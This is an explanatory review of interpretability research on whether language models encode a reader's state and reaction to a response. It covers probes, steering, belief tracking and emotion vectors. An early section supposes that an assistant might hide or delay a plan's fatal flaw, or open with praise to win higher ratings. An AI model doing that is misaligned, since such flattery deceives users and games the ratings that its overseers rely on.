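# Do language models represent how a reader will react to their response?

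## The question, and five things a probe might be reading

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train some of these models further to serve as chat assistants, whose answers can reassure people, annoy them, or change their minds. Researchers have found information inside models about the user, such as the user's apparent age or mood. A narrower question is whether a model, while it answers, also contains an estimate of what the user will think or feel after reading the answer.

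Suppose a user proudly shares a business plan for a meal-delivery company. The assistant replies that the plan is carefully laid out but cannot work as it stands, because each delivery costs more than the customer pays for the meal. The user feels deflated and writes back only "ok, thanks". In a chat, the reader of a response is the user. A researcher examining the model's internals during this exchange could be looking for any of five things.

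| Symbol | Quantity | Value in the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Current reader state: what the reader believes, feels or wants before reading the response | Proud; believes the plan will work |
| A | Forthcoming response: the answer the model is about to write or is partway through writing | Courteous and critical; names a fatal flaw |
| S1 | Post-response reader state: what the reader believes, feels or wants after reading the response, whether or not they say so | Deflated; no longer believes the plan will work |
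| U | Next message: the text the reader sends after the response, if any | "ok, thanks" |
| R | Score: a rating or reward that a person, a reward model (a model that imitates human ratings) or an automatic checker gives the response | High from a grader who checks the arithmetic, perhaps low from the user |

S1 and U are the easiest pair to confuse. A contented user who has just learned a train time might also write "ok, thanks", and a user who writes nothing still has a reaction. People who build simulated users have had to make the same distinction. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) uses a template for the simulated user's mental state, with one entry for whether the assistant's last turn changed that state and another for what the user will say next and why. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025), a framework for evaluating emotional support from language models, includes an internal thought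 that forms after the user takes in the information and before the user puts anything into words. The framework assumes that the same user, in the same prior state and after the same dialogue, always has the same thought, although the wording of the user's reply may vary. That assumption is probably too strong for real people, but it does show that S1 depends on both S0 and A. An investor who had doubts about the meal-delivery plan from the start could feel relieved by the same reply.

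The question matters because a model that represents its effect on a reader could choose its words for that effect. It could mention the flaw gently, which most people would call tact. It could also delay mentioning the flaw until the fourth paragraph, or omit it, because the user will be happier that way. A model that only forecasts dialogue need not do either, even if it could predict the reply "ok, thanks" exactly. The course text *The Optimal Predictor Machine generates text* (2025) states that a language model's belief about the next word depends on the words so far and on how often such sequences occur in a huge collection of texts, whereas people in conversation also consider the consequences of their word choice.

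That description fits a model fresh from pretraining, where it learns to predict ordinary text. It fits a finished assistant less well, because developers go on to train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that training, a score for the whole response determines which tendencies get stronger, so consequences do shape the model, at least in the form of R. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) treats estimating a distribution of text and predicting a response as separate goals that often conflict, and *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the trade-off between models that act and models that predict may be fundamental. Still, training on scores does not have to produce an estimate of the reader. A model could learn to open with praise because praise raises the score, without representing how the user will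 feel. A model that does represent the user's feelings could write the same reply to the business plan, so you can't tell from the reply alone which kind of model wrote it.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, a vector, and a stack of layers then revises that vector step by step. These vectors are the model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the running vector, called the residual stream, as a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out a normalization step, the rule is

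h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. Attn_ℓ is the contribution of the layer's attention module, which brings in information from other tokens. MLP_ℓ is the contribution of a second module, which transforms the vector at that one position. In a chat model, attention reaches only backwards, so the vector at a token can depend on any earlier text but not on later text.

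A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from activations while the model itself stays fixed. The usual kind is linear, with the form

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

The probe multiplies the numbers in the vector h by weights W, adds a constant b, and passes the total through a function g that converts it into an output such as a probability. Training finds the W and b that give the smallest error on labeled examples. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did this for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which belong with S0 because they are in place before the response. They had language models role-play users with known attributes (4,000 conversations for age), trained probes on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B for 80% of the conversations, and tested them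 on the other 20%. The best test accuracy for age was 98%.

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If nine users in ten write something polite after a reply, a probe that always outputs "polite" is 90% accurate without using any information from the model. Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead. The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random case that has the property than to a random case that lacks it, so guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. With three deflated readers and two contented ones, there are six such pairs, and a probe that ranks five of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.83.

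A high AUROC shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the label, but the model may not use that information. Barez and colleagues point out that it can be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may also be detecting something other than the property it is named for. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how well a probe can do from vocabulary alone by replacing activations with static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. Averaged over a story, which discards word order, these vectors classified twelve emotions with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, even though the writer of the stories was told never to name the emotion. Language models still did better on several of the tests. But a probe for "the reader will be disappointed" might get a respectable score from little more than the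 words that tend to appear around disappointment. *Excess Separability* (2026) advises interpreting probe accuracy only against a declared control. It also cautions that a failed probe is weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear reading at one place did not work.

Steering can provide evidence that a direction influences the model's output, which probe accuracy alone cannot. The researcher adds a vector v to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the output changes consistently. The vector can be a probe's own weights or the difference between the average activations in two contrasting sets of examples. When Chen and colleagues steered their chatbot towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights to Hawaii were available; without steering, it had suggested both direct and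 connecting flights. The most accurate probes were not the best for steering. For age, the probes with 98% accuracy produced the intended change on 90% of the 30 test questions, while a second set with 96% accuracy produced it on all of them. Barez and colleagues warn that an added vector may disturb several features at once. A vector labeled "deflated reader" could therefore change the reply to the business plan through S0 or through the planned tone of A, without involving S1.

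### How one quantity passes for another

In everyday conversations the five quantities tend to rise and fall together. A cheerful user gets a warm reply, likes it, writes "thanks so much!" and clicks the thumbs-up. Someone who trains a probe for S1 on such conversations could end up with a probe for any of the five and see nearly the same score.

In the business plan example, these probes would give different results. A probe that had learned S0 would classify the reader as happy. One that had learned the tone of A would correctly classify the reader as unhappy, but it would be wrong about the relieved investor. One that had learned U would classify the reader as mildly polite. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) found a small case of this in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, where the output of their probe for successful persuasion jumped at a closing "Have a nice day!" in a conversation where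 the person had refused.

S1 and U can already be confused in a probe's training labels. If nobody asked the readers how they felt, researchers have to infer S1 from what the readers wrote next, so a probe trained on those labels is actually a probe for U.

A linear probe can also combine things the model represents separately. If one direction in the activations tracks the reader's mood before the reply and another tracks how harsh the reply is, the probe can subtract the second from the first and get a fair estimate of S1, the mood afterwards. The model itself might never have computed that estimate.

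### Three moments at which to read the activations

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template joins the messages into that sequence and adds reserved tokens that mark where each turn starts and ends and whose turn it is. The three traditional roles are system (background instructions that the user does not see), user and assistant (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). To prompt a reply, the template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates tokens until it produces the closing marker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these markers as structural delimiters that models learn to parse, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that different model families use entirely different sequences for the same role. The last token before the reply can be a colon in one model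 and a line break in another, which matters because researchers often probe at that token.

The markers also affect what the model learns. In instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests, developers mask the user's turns, so the model learns to write responses but isn't trained to predict what users write. Lambert notes that the same applies to later stages. Any skill an assistant has at predicting a user's reply, such as "ok, thanks", would then come mainly from pretraining. That skill is a rival explanation for many apparent predictions of a reader's reaction.

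**The end of the prompt.** The model has read the business plan and every sign of pride in the user's message, so it has all the evidence about S0 that it will get before replying. It hasn't yet written any of A. Chat systems commonly pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a blunt reply or a gentle one. The activations may still hold something like a plan. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) measured emotion-related activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight prompts where the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply. Values at the colon just before the reply correlated with values over its first 20 tokens at r = 0.87, compared with r = 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that probes at a single header token carry information about the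 state that the following response expresses, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before generation to predict whether a model would succeed at a task. These results concern the model's own output. To estimate S1 at this point, the model would also have to predict the reader's reaction, averaging over the replies it might still give.

**Partway through the response.** Part of A has been written and the rest is still open. If the assistant has written that the plan is carefully laid out, followed by "but", a signal of disappointment at that token could be a detection feature, meaning that the property is present in text already written, or a prediction feature, meaning that it is likely to appear later. If assistants usually praise first and criticize afterwards, a probe can also do well just by tracking how far along the reply is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States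 Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed this problem in probes that predict success from points along a chain of reasoning. Its control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were reading more than position. A probe for a reader's reaction partway through a reply needs a similar control to show that its score doesn't come from position alone.

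**The end of the response.** A is complete, and the model has all the information it will get before the user answers. It still has no access to S1. The user may have resigned from a job that morning to start the company, and if the message did not mention it, the activations can reflect it only as a guess. Researchers usually read R at this point. A standard reward model, in Lambert's account, is a language model with a small linear layer on top that turns the final vector, often the one at the last token, into a single number r. It is trained on the assumption that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) did something similar with linear probes on a frozen model, using 32,000 pairs of replies for training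 and 8,000 for evaluation. However, it averaged the activations over the last 384 tokens, which in a short conversation include the user's message as well as the reply, so the probe reads R from a mixture of S0 and A.

After the user replies "ok, thanks", those words are part of the model's input. A probe at any later token may be detecting a reaction that has already happened, so its score isn't evidence that the model predicted the reaction.

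## The reader's state before the response

S0 has the most evidence of the five quantities. Researchers have found signals in model activations for a user's age and education, the beliefs of a character in a story, and the emotions of both participants in a conversation. A model would need an estimate of the reader's initial state to predict how an answer would change the reader.

### Traits of the user

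Chen and colleagues built their dashboard in 2024 to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. They could not find real conversations with labeled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations through role-play.

The researchers' two sets of probes use activations from different tokens. For the "reading" probes, they appended a sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and used the activations at its last token. For the "control" probes, they used the last token of the user's message. To test steering, they wrote 30 questions per attribute and generated two answers to each, pushing the activations towards opposite values of the attribute. They then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its value, where guessing would be right about half the time.

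| Attribute | Accuracy, reading probes | Accuracy, control probes | Steering success, reading probes | Steering success, control probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The control probes are the better evidence for S0. The appended sentence is close to a question about the user, so it may prompt the model to work out something it would not have computed while answering. The control probes do nearly as well without that sentence, and their directions steer better on all four attributes.

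Some caution is warranted because the conversations are synthetic. GPT-4 agreed with the assigned label in 88% of the age conversations, and it could not determine a user's education level unless the chat stated it. The probes did better on both attributes, but they were trained on thousands of labeled examples and may have partly learned how GPT-3.5 portrays teenagers and graduates.

*What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, found similar directions in several chatbots whose parameters anyone can download. According to its 2025 poster, moving the activations along these directions had the same effect on the answers to 120 requests as putting the user's details in the prompt.

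A model's estimate of the user also changes with the evidence. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* applied an age probe to Llama-3.2-3B in conversations where a second person takes over the keyboard, such as a mother after her small child. The probe's output switched almost immediately if the newcomer mentioned the change, and otherwise within an average of zero to two turns, depending on the new user's age group. When asked outright for the user's age group, the same model mostly answered "child", whoever was writing, so asking a model about its reader can miss information that a probe finds.

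A response doesn't change traits like a reader's age, so the reader's state is the same before (S0) and after (S1), and findings about these traits aren't evidence of whether models predict reactions. Beliefs and emotions are more useful to study because a single response can change them.

### Beliefs, and how a model looks them up

In one of the stories that Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. A statement follows the story, for example that the pitcher contains almond milk. One probe had to classify the statement as true or false from Noor's point of view, and another from an all-knowing observer's.

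The researchers trained these probes on individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. Many heads encoded the observer's view. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

They then steered the best heads towards the case where a statement is true for the character and false for the observer. Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on questions about characters with false beliefs, but fell from 95% to 85% on characters with true beliefs. The share of stories where it got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, and steering in random directions had almost no effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share with both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. The steering there seems mostly to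 have exchanged one kind of error for another.

Noor's belief after seeing the swap partly resembles S1, since new information has changed it, as reading a response can change a user's state. But the story states that Noor saw the swap. When an assistant has just told a user that a business plan can't work, the text doesn't yet show whether the user accepts the criticism.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model gets from such a story to an answer. Their explanation depends on how attention works. Each token produces a query, earlier tokens hold keys, and where a query matches a key, the attention head copies information from the earlier token to the later one. The stories were very simple: Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what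 Carla believes her container holds. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the steps are roughly these:

1. The model tags each character, container and drink with an "ordering ID", which records whether it came first or second in the story.
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores the tags of the character and container that go with it, so that Carla, her container and the drink are bound together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model copies their tags to the last token. Attention matches them to the tags stored at "coffee" and brings back the drink's own tag, "second".
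4. The model uses that tag to look back again, and this time it fetches the word "coffee".

The evidence comes from copying activations between two runs. The correct answer in the first run was "coffee". The second run used a story with the characters in the opposite order and different drinks, so its correct answer was "tea". When the researchers copied the last token's activations from the second run into the first at a layer after the 56th, the first run's answer changed to "tea", so the model had already fetched the word by then. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if those layers hold only the tag "first", which leads to tea in the second story but beer in the first. The effect was consistent across 80 test cases, all of which the model had answered correctly before the copying.

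If the text also says that one character can watch the other, the model performs a third lookback, which brings information about the observed character to later tokens. Prakash and colleagues are less sure exactly what this lookback retrieves, because they can't determine that from stories with only two characters.

*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) tested whether Qwen3-8B tracks the beliefs of its own user, using 121 popular claims, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space. A simulated user hinted at believing a claim, doubting it or being unsure, then chatted about something else for three to six turns and returned to the claim with a neutral question. At the last token of that question, a probe identified the user's belief 81.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a classifier that used only word counts.

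The experiment then blocked the last token from attending to the user's first message and retrained the probes. Accuracy for the user's belief fell to between 38% and 40%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three options. Accuracy for whether the claim was true stayed above 80%. The model was therefore probably retrieving the belief from the first message when the question came, rather than maintaining it through the off-topic turns. However, the test blocks many routes at once and can't rule out that the belief was stored in some other form. Steering also failed. The difference between a believing and a disbelieving user pointed in a different direction for almost every claim, with little sign of a general "this user believes it" vector.

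These results affect which tokens a probe for S0 or S1 should read. If a model retrieves a belief only when the context requires it, a probe can fail at one token and succeed at the next. The users in this experiment hold one belief throughout. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* leaves the more interesting case, a user who changes their mind after the assistant's explanation, to future work.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

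The most detailed study of emotion so far is the one that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2026. They started from 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels the emotion, without ever naming it. The vector for an emotion e is

v_e = (average activation over stories about e) − (average over all the emotions)

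The averages leave out the first 49 tokens of each story, where the emotion may not yet be clear. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues.

Several checks suggest that the vectors represent more than vocabulary. In a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, the activations changed as the researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous, even though nearly all the words stayed the same. The vectors also affect what the model does. When the model chose between pairs of activities, adding the "blissful" vector to its activations on the words for an activity raised that activity's preference score by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the score by an average of 303 points.

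The main axis of variation among the vectors runs from unpleasant to pleasant and correlates with human ratings of the same words at r = 0.81. *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) reports a similar axis in two much smaller models, Apertus-8B (r = 0.76) and Gemma-4-E4B (r = 0.83). In Gemma, the axis was strong in the early layers and collapsed towards the later ones, so a layer that suits one model may be useless in another.

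A user's emotion and the assistant's are often alike, which makes it hard to tell which one an emotion vector tracks. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight prompts where the two should differ. In one, the user has put an entire retirement fund into a cryptocurrency on a coworker's recommendation. In another, the user calls the assistant's last response a waste of time. The vectors' values at a period near the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (r = 0.11) with their values a few words later, at the colon just before the reply.

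The emotion vector values at the colon largely reflect the reply. They predict the reply's emotion much better than values in the user's message do (r = 0.87 against 0.59). Part of the higher figure may come from a standard assistant manner, since the "loving" vector rose at the colon on all eight prompts, whatever the user felt. The three correlations between the user's message, the colon and the reply were also probably computed over different selections of vectors. If they all came from the same set, the reply's values would have to be almost exactly a weighted sum of those at the colon and in the user's message. The gap between 0.87 and 0.59 still suggests that the values at the colon reflect the reply, which agrees with other evidence that activations predict the response. Interpreting these values as the user's mood will therefore often be wrong.

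Reading them earlier, during the user's message, is safer but can still mislead. In another prompt, the user writes, "I feel really great right now", and reports having taken Tylenol. When the dose was 8,000 mg instead of 1,000 mg, the "terrified" vector was more active in the late layers while the model was still processing the user's words. The user isn't terrified, and Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the signal as the model's assessment of the situation. The signal could also look like S1, since an honest reply will probably frighten this user, but either the danger itself or the worried reply the model is about to write is enough to explain it.

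### The search for a lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal in the model that would reflect a speaker's emotion at every token, including those where the emotion makes no difference to the words. They generated dialogues that began with a description of how a character feels. The character then showed the feeling, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. They tested whether a probe could identify the emotion from 15 options, where guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

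| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

Despite the good scores, the researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the synthetic dialogues. When they ran it over a large collection of ordinary documents, the values were low throughout, and the passages with the highest values had little emotional content. A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe misses. Alternatively, the information could stay where it first appeared in the text and be retrieved by attention when needed, much like the lookbacks for beliefs.

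*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) trained probes on about 400,000 Reddit-style messages in seven categories (six emotions and neutral), with accuracy up to 81% in Qwen3-8B. The tone of the opening message remained detectable for hundreds of tokens afterwards. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because attention can retrieve the tone again at each new token, so a probe will keep detecting it even if no signal persists in between. A sad message also tends to get a gentle reply, and a probe on the reply's activations could predict the sadness from the gentleness. Zhang and Zhong also used two-layer probes, which can detect patterns that linear probes can't.

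The failed search also led Sofroniew and colleagues to what they call "emotion deflection" vectors. In a related set of dialogues, each speaker felt one emotion and displayed another, and the vectors for the hidden emotion turned out to respond to the act of hiding it. The anger deflection vector was active when people said that they weren't angry, or that it was okay, in situations where they might well have been angry. When the researchers added the sadness deflection vector to a grieving character, the character said "I'm fine" and asked to be left alone. The founder who feels deflated and writes "ok, thanks" is also hiding an emotion, so a researcher who trained a probe for the founder's unspoken disappointment could end up with a detector for polite brevity.

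### Whose emotion is it?

Suppose the proud founder also writes, "My brother is furious that I quit my job." A probe for the user's mood may then classify the user as angry. Its training conversations probably contained few emotions other than the user's, so it would not have learned to distinguish the user's emotions from other people's. This problem is called entity binding. The activations have to connect an attribute to the right person, and the probe has to read that connection as well as the attribute.

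Models do make such connections. The ordering IDs in Llama are one example, and Prakash and colleagues cite earlier work that found related "binding IDs". Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, each followed by a sentence that refers to both people again. At a word like "her", which has no emotional meaning itself, the vector for that woman's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

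So the model tracks who feels what, but the emotion vector alone does not show who feels the emotion. The "calm" vector is the same for the user, the user's friend and a character in a novel. A researcher can work out whose emotion it is only from the token where the vector is active, and even that can fail, as in the example of the user with the Tylenol.

High accuracy on Zhang and Zhong's data doesn't show that a probe tracks the writer's emotion. Each example is one message by one writer, so a probe for "the writer is angry" and a probe for "this text contains anger" would get about the same score. A better test would keep the same emotion words but swap who feels them, pairing a furious user who has a proud brother with a proud user who has a furious brother. A probe that tracks the user's emotion should change its answer between the two, unlike one that responds to emotion anywhere in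 the text.

Probes for S1 have the same problem, and it can arise in more places because the response adds its own emotional words. If the assistant writes that investors may be disappointed by the margins, a probe for the reader's disappointment could detect the investors' disappointment instead.

### The other speaker's emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for vectors that distinguish the two sides of a conversation. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion. For example, an excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. This produced four kinds of vector: the person's emotion and the assistant's emotion, each measured during the person's turns and during the assistant's turns.

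They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The vector for the person's emotion during the person's turns was very similar to the one for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turns. The two vectors for the party who wasn't speaking were also very similar to each other. Vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles between these two groups. The model seems to use one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of whoever is not. Dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" showed the same pattern, so it isn't specific to the roles of user and assistant. The vectors from the stories resemble those for the current speaker.

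An "other speaker" vector measured during the assistant's turn, when the other speaker is the reader, is the closest known candidate for S1. It is largely separate from the emotion the assistant itself is expressing, and it also affects the reply. In an appendix, the researchers steered with these vectors after a plain "Hi, Claude." The vector for an afraid other speaker led Claude to offer reassurance, and the one for an angry other speaker led it to apologize. With the corresponding present-speaker vectors, Claude expressed the emotion as its own. Some steered replies were close to nonsense, including one that welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership, so the effect is clear for some emotions and not for others.

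The way the dialogues were made prevents this from establishing S1. The prompt specified one emotion for the person and one for the AI, for an entire dialogue of 6 to 10 exchanges. A person assigned anger is angry before reading a reply and just as angry afterwards. Suppose that the activations during the assistant's turn contain one part, f, that depends on how the person felt when sending the last message, and another, g, that depends on how the person will feel after reading the reply. Averaging over dialogues with an angry person, and subtracting the average over all emotions, gives

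v_angry = f(angry) + g(angry)

with f and g measured relative to their averages. Both parts carry the same label, so the procedure can't separate them. If the model never computes S1, then g is zero, and the result is still a clean vector for anger that works in steering. The person's next message will sound angry too, so the vector could also contain a forecast of U.

Because the assistant's emotion is chosen at random, independently of the person's, the tone of the reply should reveal little about how the person feels, which makes A a weaker rival explanation. But the person's mood also doesn't depend on what the assistant says. An angry person stays angry whether the assistant is kind or contemptuous, so a dataset like this has almost no examples of the reactions that S1 is about.

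The steering results fit S0 slightly better than S1. When steered with the vector for an angry other speaker, Claude said "I understand you're upset" as part of its reply, and with the vector for a nervous other speaker, it told the user not to worry. Both replies treat the emotion as one the user already feels. But a model that predicted its answer would cause fear might also add reassurance, so these replies don't rule out S1. The business plan would be a better test, because a signal for S0 should stay near pride until the end of the reply, while a signal for S1 should drop once the criticism begins. This test requires dialogues where the reply changes the person's mood.

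The "other speaker" vectors also contain some of the assistant's own reaction. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. For a nervous other speaker, they are "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated". Across all the emotions, a more agitated other speaker tends to go with a calmer present speaker (r = −0.47), but pleasantness shows no such relation. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that some of this may come from their data, because the model that wrote the dialogues may have written better ones when the two assigned emotions made a natural pair. If so, the random assignment did not fully remove A, and a vector named for the reader's anger may partly encode an apology that the assistant is about to write.

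## The model's own upcoming response

An apology that the assistant is about to write belongs to A, the forthcoming response. A is the first thing to rule out when a probe seems to read a reader's reaction, because the reaction depends on it. Before the assistant has written anything, a forecast of the reaction has to be an average over the replies it might give. If q is the conversation so far and a is one possible reply, then

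P(S1 | q) = Σ_a P(a | q) P(S1 | q, a)

The first factor, P(a | q), is the probability that the model gives reply a. The second, P(S1 | q, a), is the probability that the reader ends up in state S1 after reading that reply. A probe on the model's activations could appear to detect the reader's reaction even if the model represented only the first factor.

Suppose the assistant has three possible replies to the meal-delivery plan. The table gives invented probabilities for each reply and for how two readers would react to it.

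| Possible reply | Probability of the reply | Chance that it deflates the proud founder | Chance that it deflates the doubtful investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Courteous criticism | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Praise that leaves out the flaw | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The probability that the founder feels deflated is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.56. If the founder adds "be brutally honest", the probabilities of the three replies might change to 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Assuming the founder would react to each reply as before, the probability of feeling deflated rises to 0.84.

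Now suppose the activations encode only the probabilities of the three replies, and a researcher trains a linear probe for deflation on many conversations with proud founders. The best-fitting weights are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. The probe then outputs 0.56 and 0.84 for these two conversations, both exactly right. But the probe got its information about how founders react from the labels, not from the model.

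The probe fails when the reader changes. The assistant would give the investor the same replies with the same probabilities, so the probe again outputs 0.56, but the correct value is 0.13. This error is rare in a dataset where most readers react alike to the same reply, so the probe scores well there.

### What the activations contain before the reply

None of this would matter much if activations held little about the coming reply. In fact they hold quite a lot, and the emotion vectors just before Claude's replies are only one example. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, studied four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with the pretrained version of each. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt and let the model write a reply, always choosing the likeliest next token. They then trained small neural networks to predict six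 properties of the reply from those activations:

- its length
- the number of steps in a solution to a math problem
- the animal that the model adds to a story
- the option it picks in a multiple-choice question, after a short explanation
- whether its answer to a hard question is right
- whether it takes the correct side on a factual claim

For length and number of steps, the probes' predictions for the chat models correlated strongly with the actual values. For the other four properties, the probes did better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for the animals and 20% for the multiple-choice answers. The probes also kept some of their accuracy on a second dataset of the same kind. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own replies, the models did much worse than the probes.

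On two of the tasks, the researchers tracked the probes' accuracy through the reply. It was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret the dip as a phase in which the model works more locally, token by token. But they had trained these probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so some of the dip may arise because activations in the middle of a reply differ from those.

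Guessing is also a weak baseline, because anyone who reads the prompt can predict some features of the response. For example, if a story opens beside a pond, a duck is a likely character. Dong and colleagues call successful prediction "response planning", but they leave open whether the model uses the information. Stricter definitions of planning require that it does.

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover the content of a whole paragraph before the model wrote it. They took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the break between two paragraphs and decoded them in two ways. One was to copy the activations into a fresh run of the same model with a blank prompt and let it continue. The other was to train a linear map from the activations to a vector that a separate program, SONAR, can turn into text. They then measured how similar the decoded text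 was to the real next paragraph by comparing vectors that summarize the meaning of each.

| Source of the text | Average similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt, nothing copied | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the activations | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text, with the paragraph written afresh | 0.82 |

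The activations at the break are about as informative as seeing the first five tokens. They encode the subject better than the details. With the linear map, 76% of the decoded paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3% matched the original in more than basic details.

The signal doesn't reach very far ahead. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt, they recovered little beyond its general subject. They also had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. The decoded text's similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break between the paragraphs, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

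Suppose a chat assistant praises the founder in its first paragraph and names the flaw in its second. If chat assistants work like these small models, its activations may contain little about the flaw until it reaches the paragraph break. A prediction that the flaw will leave the founder deflated would appear just as late. However, Pochinkov and colleagues point out that a plan could be spread over many tokens, and decoding one token at a time would miss it.

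### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

Correctness is more like a reader's reaction than length or subject, because it doesn't depend on the reply alone. Whether an answer is right depends on the answer and the facts, much as deflation depends on the reply and the reader. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* defines a model's expected success on a question with the same kind of average,

s(q) = Σ_a P(a | q) c(a)

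where c(a) is 1 if answer a is correct and 0 if it isn't. The researchers estimated s(q) by sampling 50 answers to each question, or 5 for their largest model, and counting the correct ones.

In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using one answer per question. They took the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had answered. Their probe is the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for those it got wrong. For comparison, they trained a classifier that used only an embedding of the question's text from another company's model. They trained both methods on general trivia, then tested them on other subjects as well. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the six models.

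| Test questions | Text-only classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.76–0.85 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.66–0.71 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Grade-school math problems | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On general trivia, the text-only classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models, so a high score there doesn't require access to the model's activations. On birth years and cities, the probe did better for every model, which suggests that it had learned something about the model as well as the topic. Neither method worked well on the math problems.

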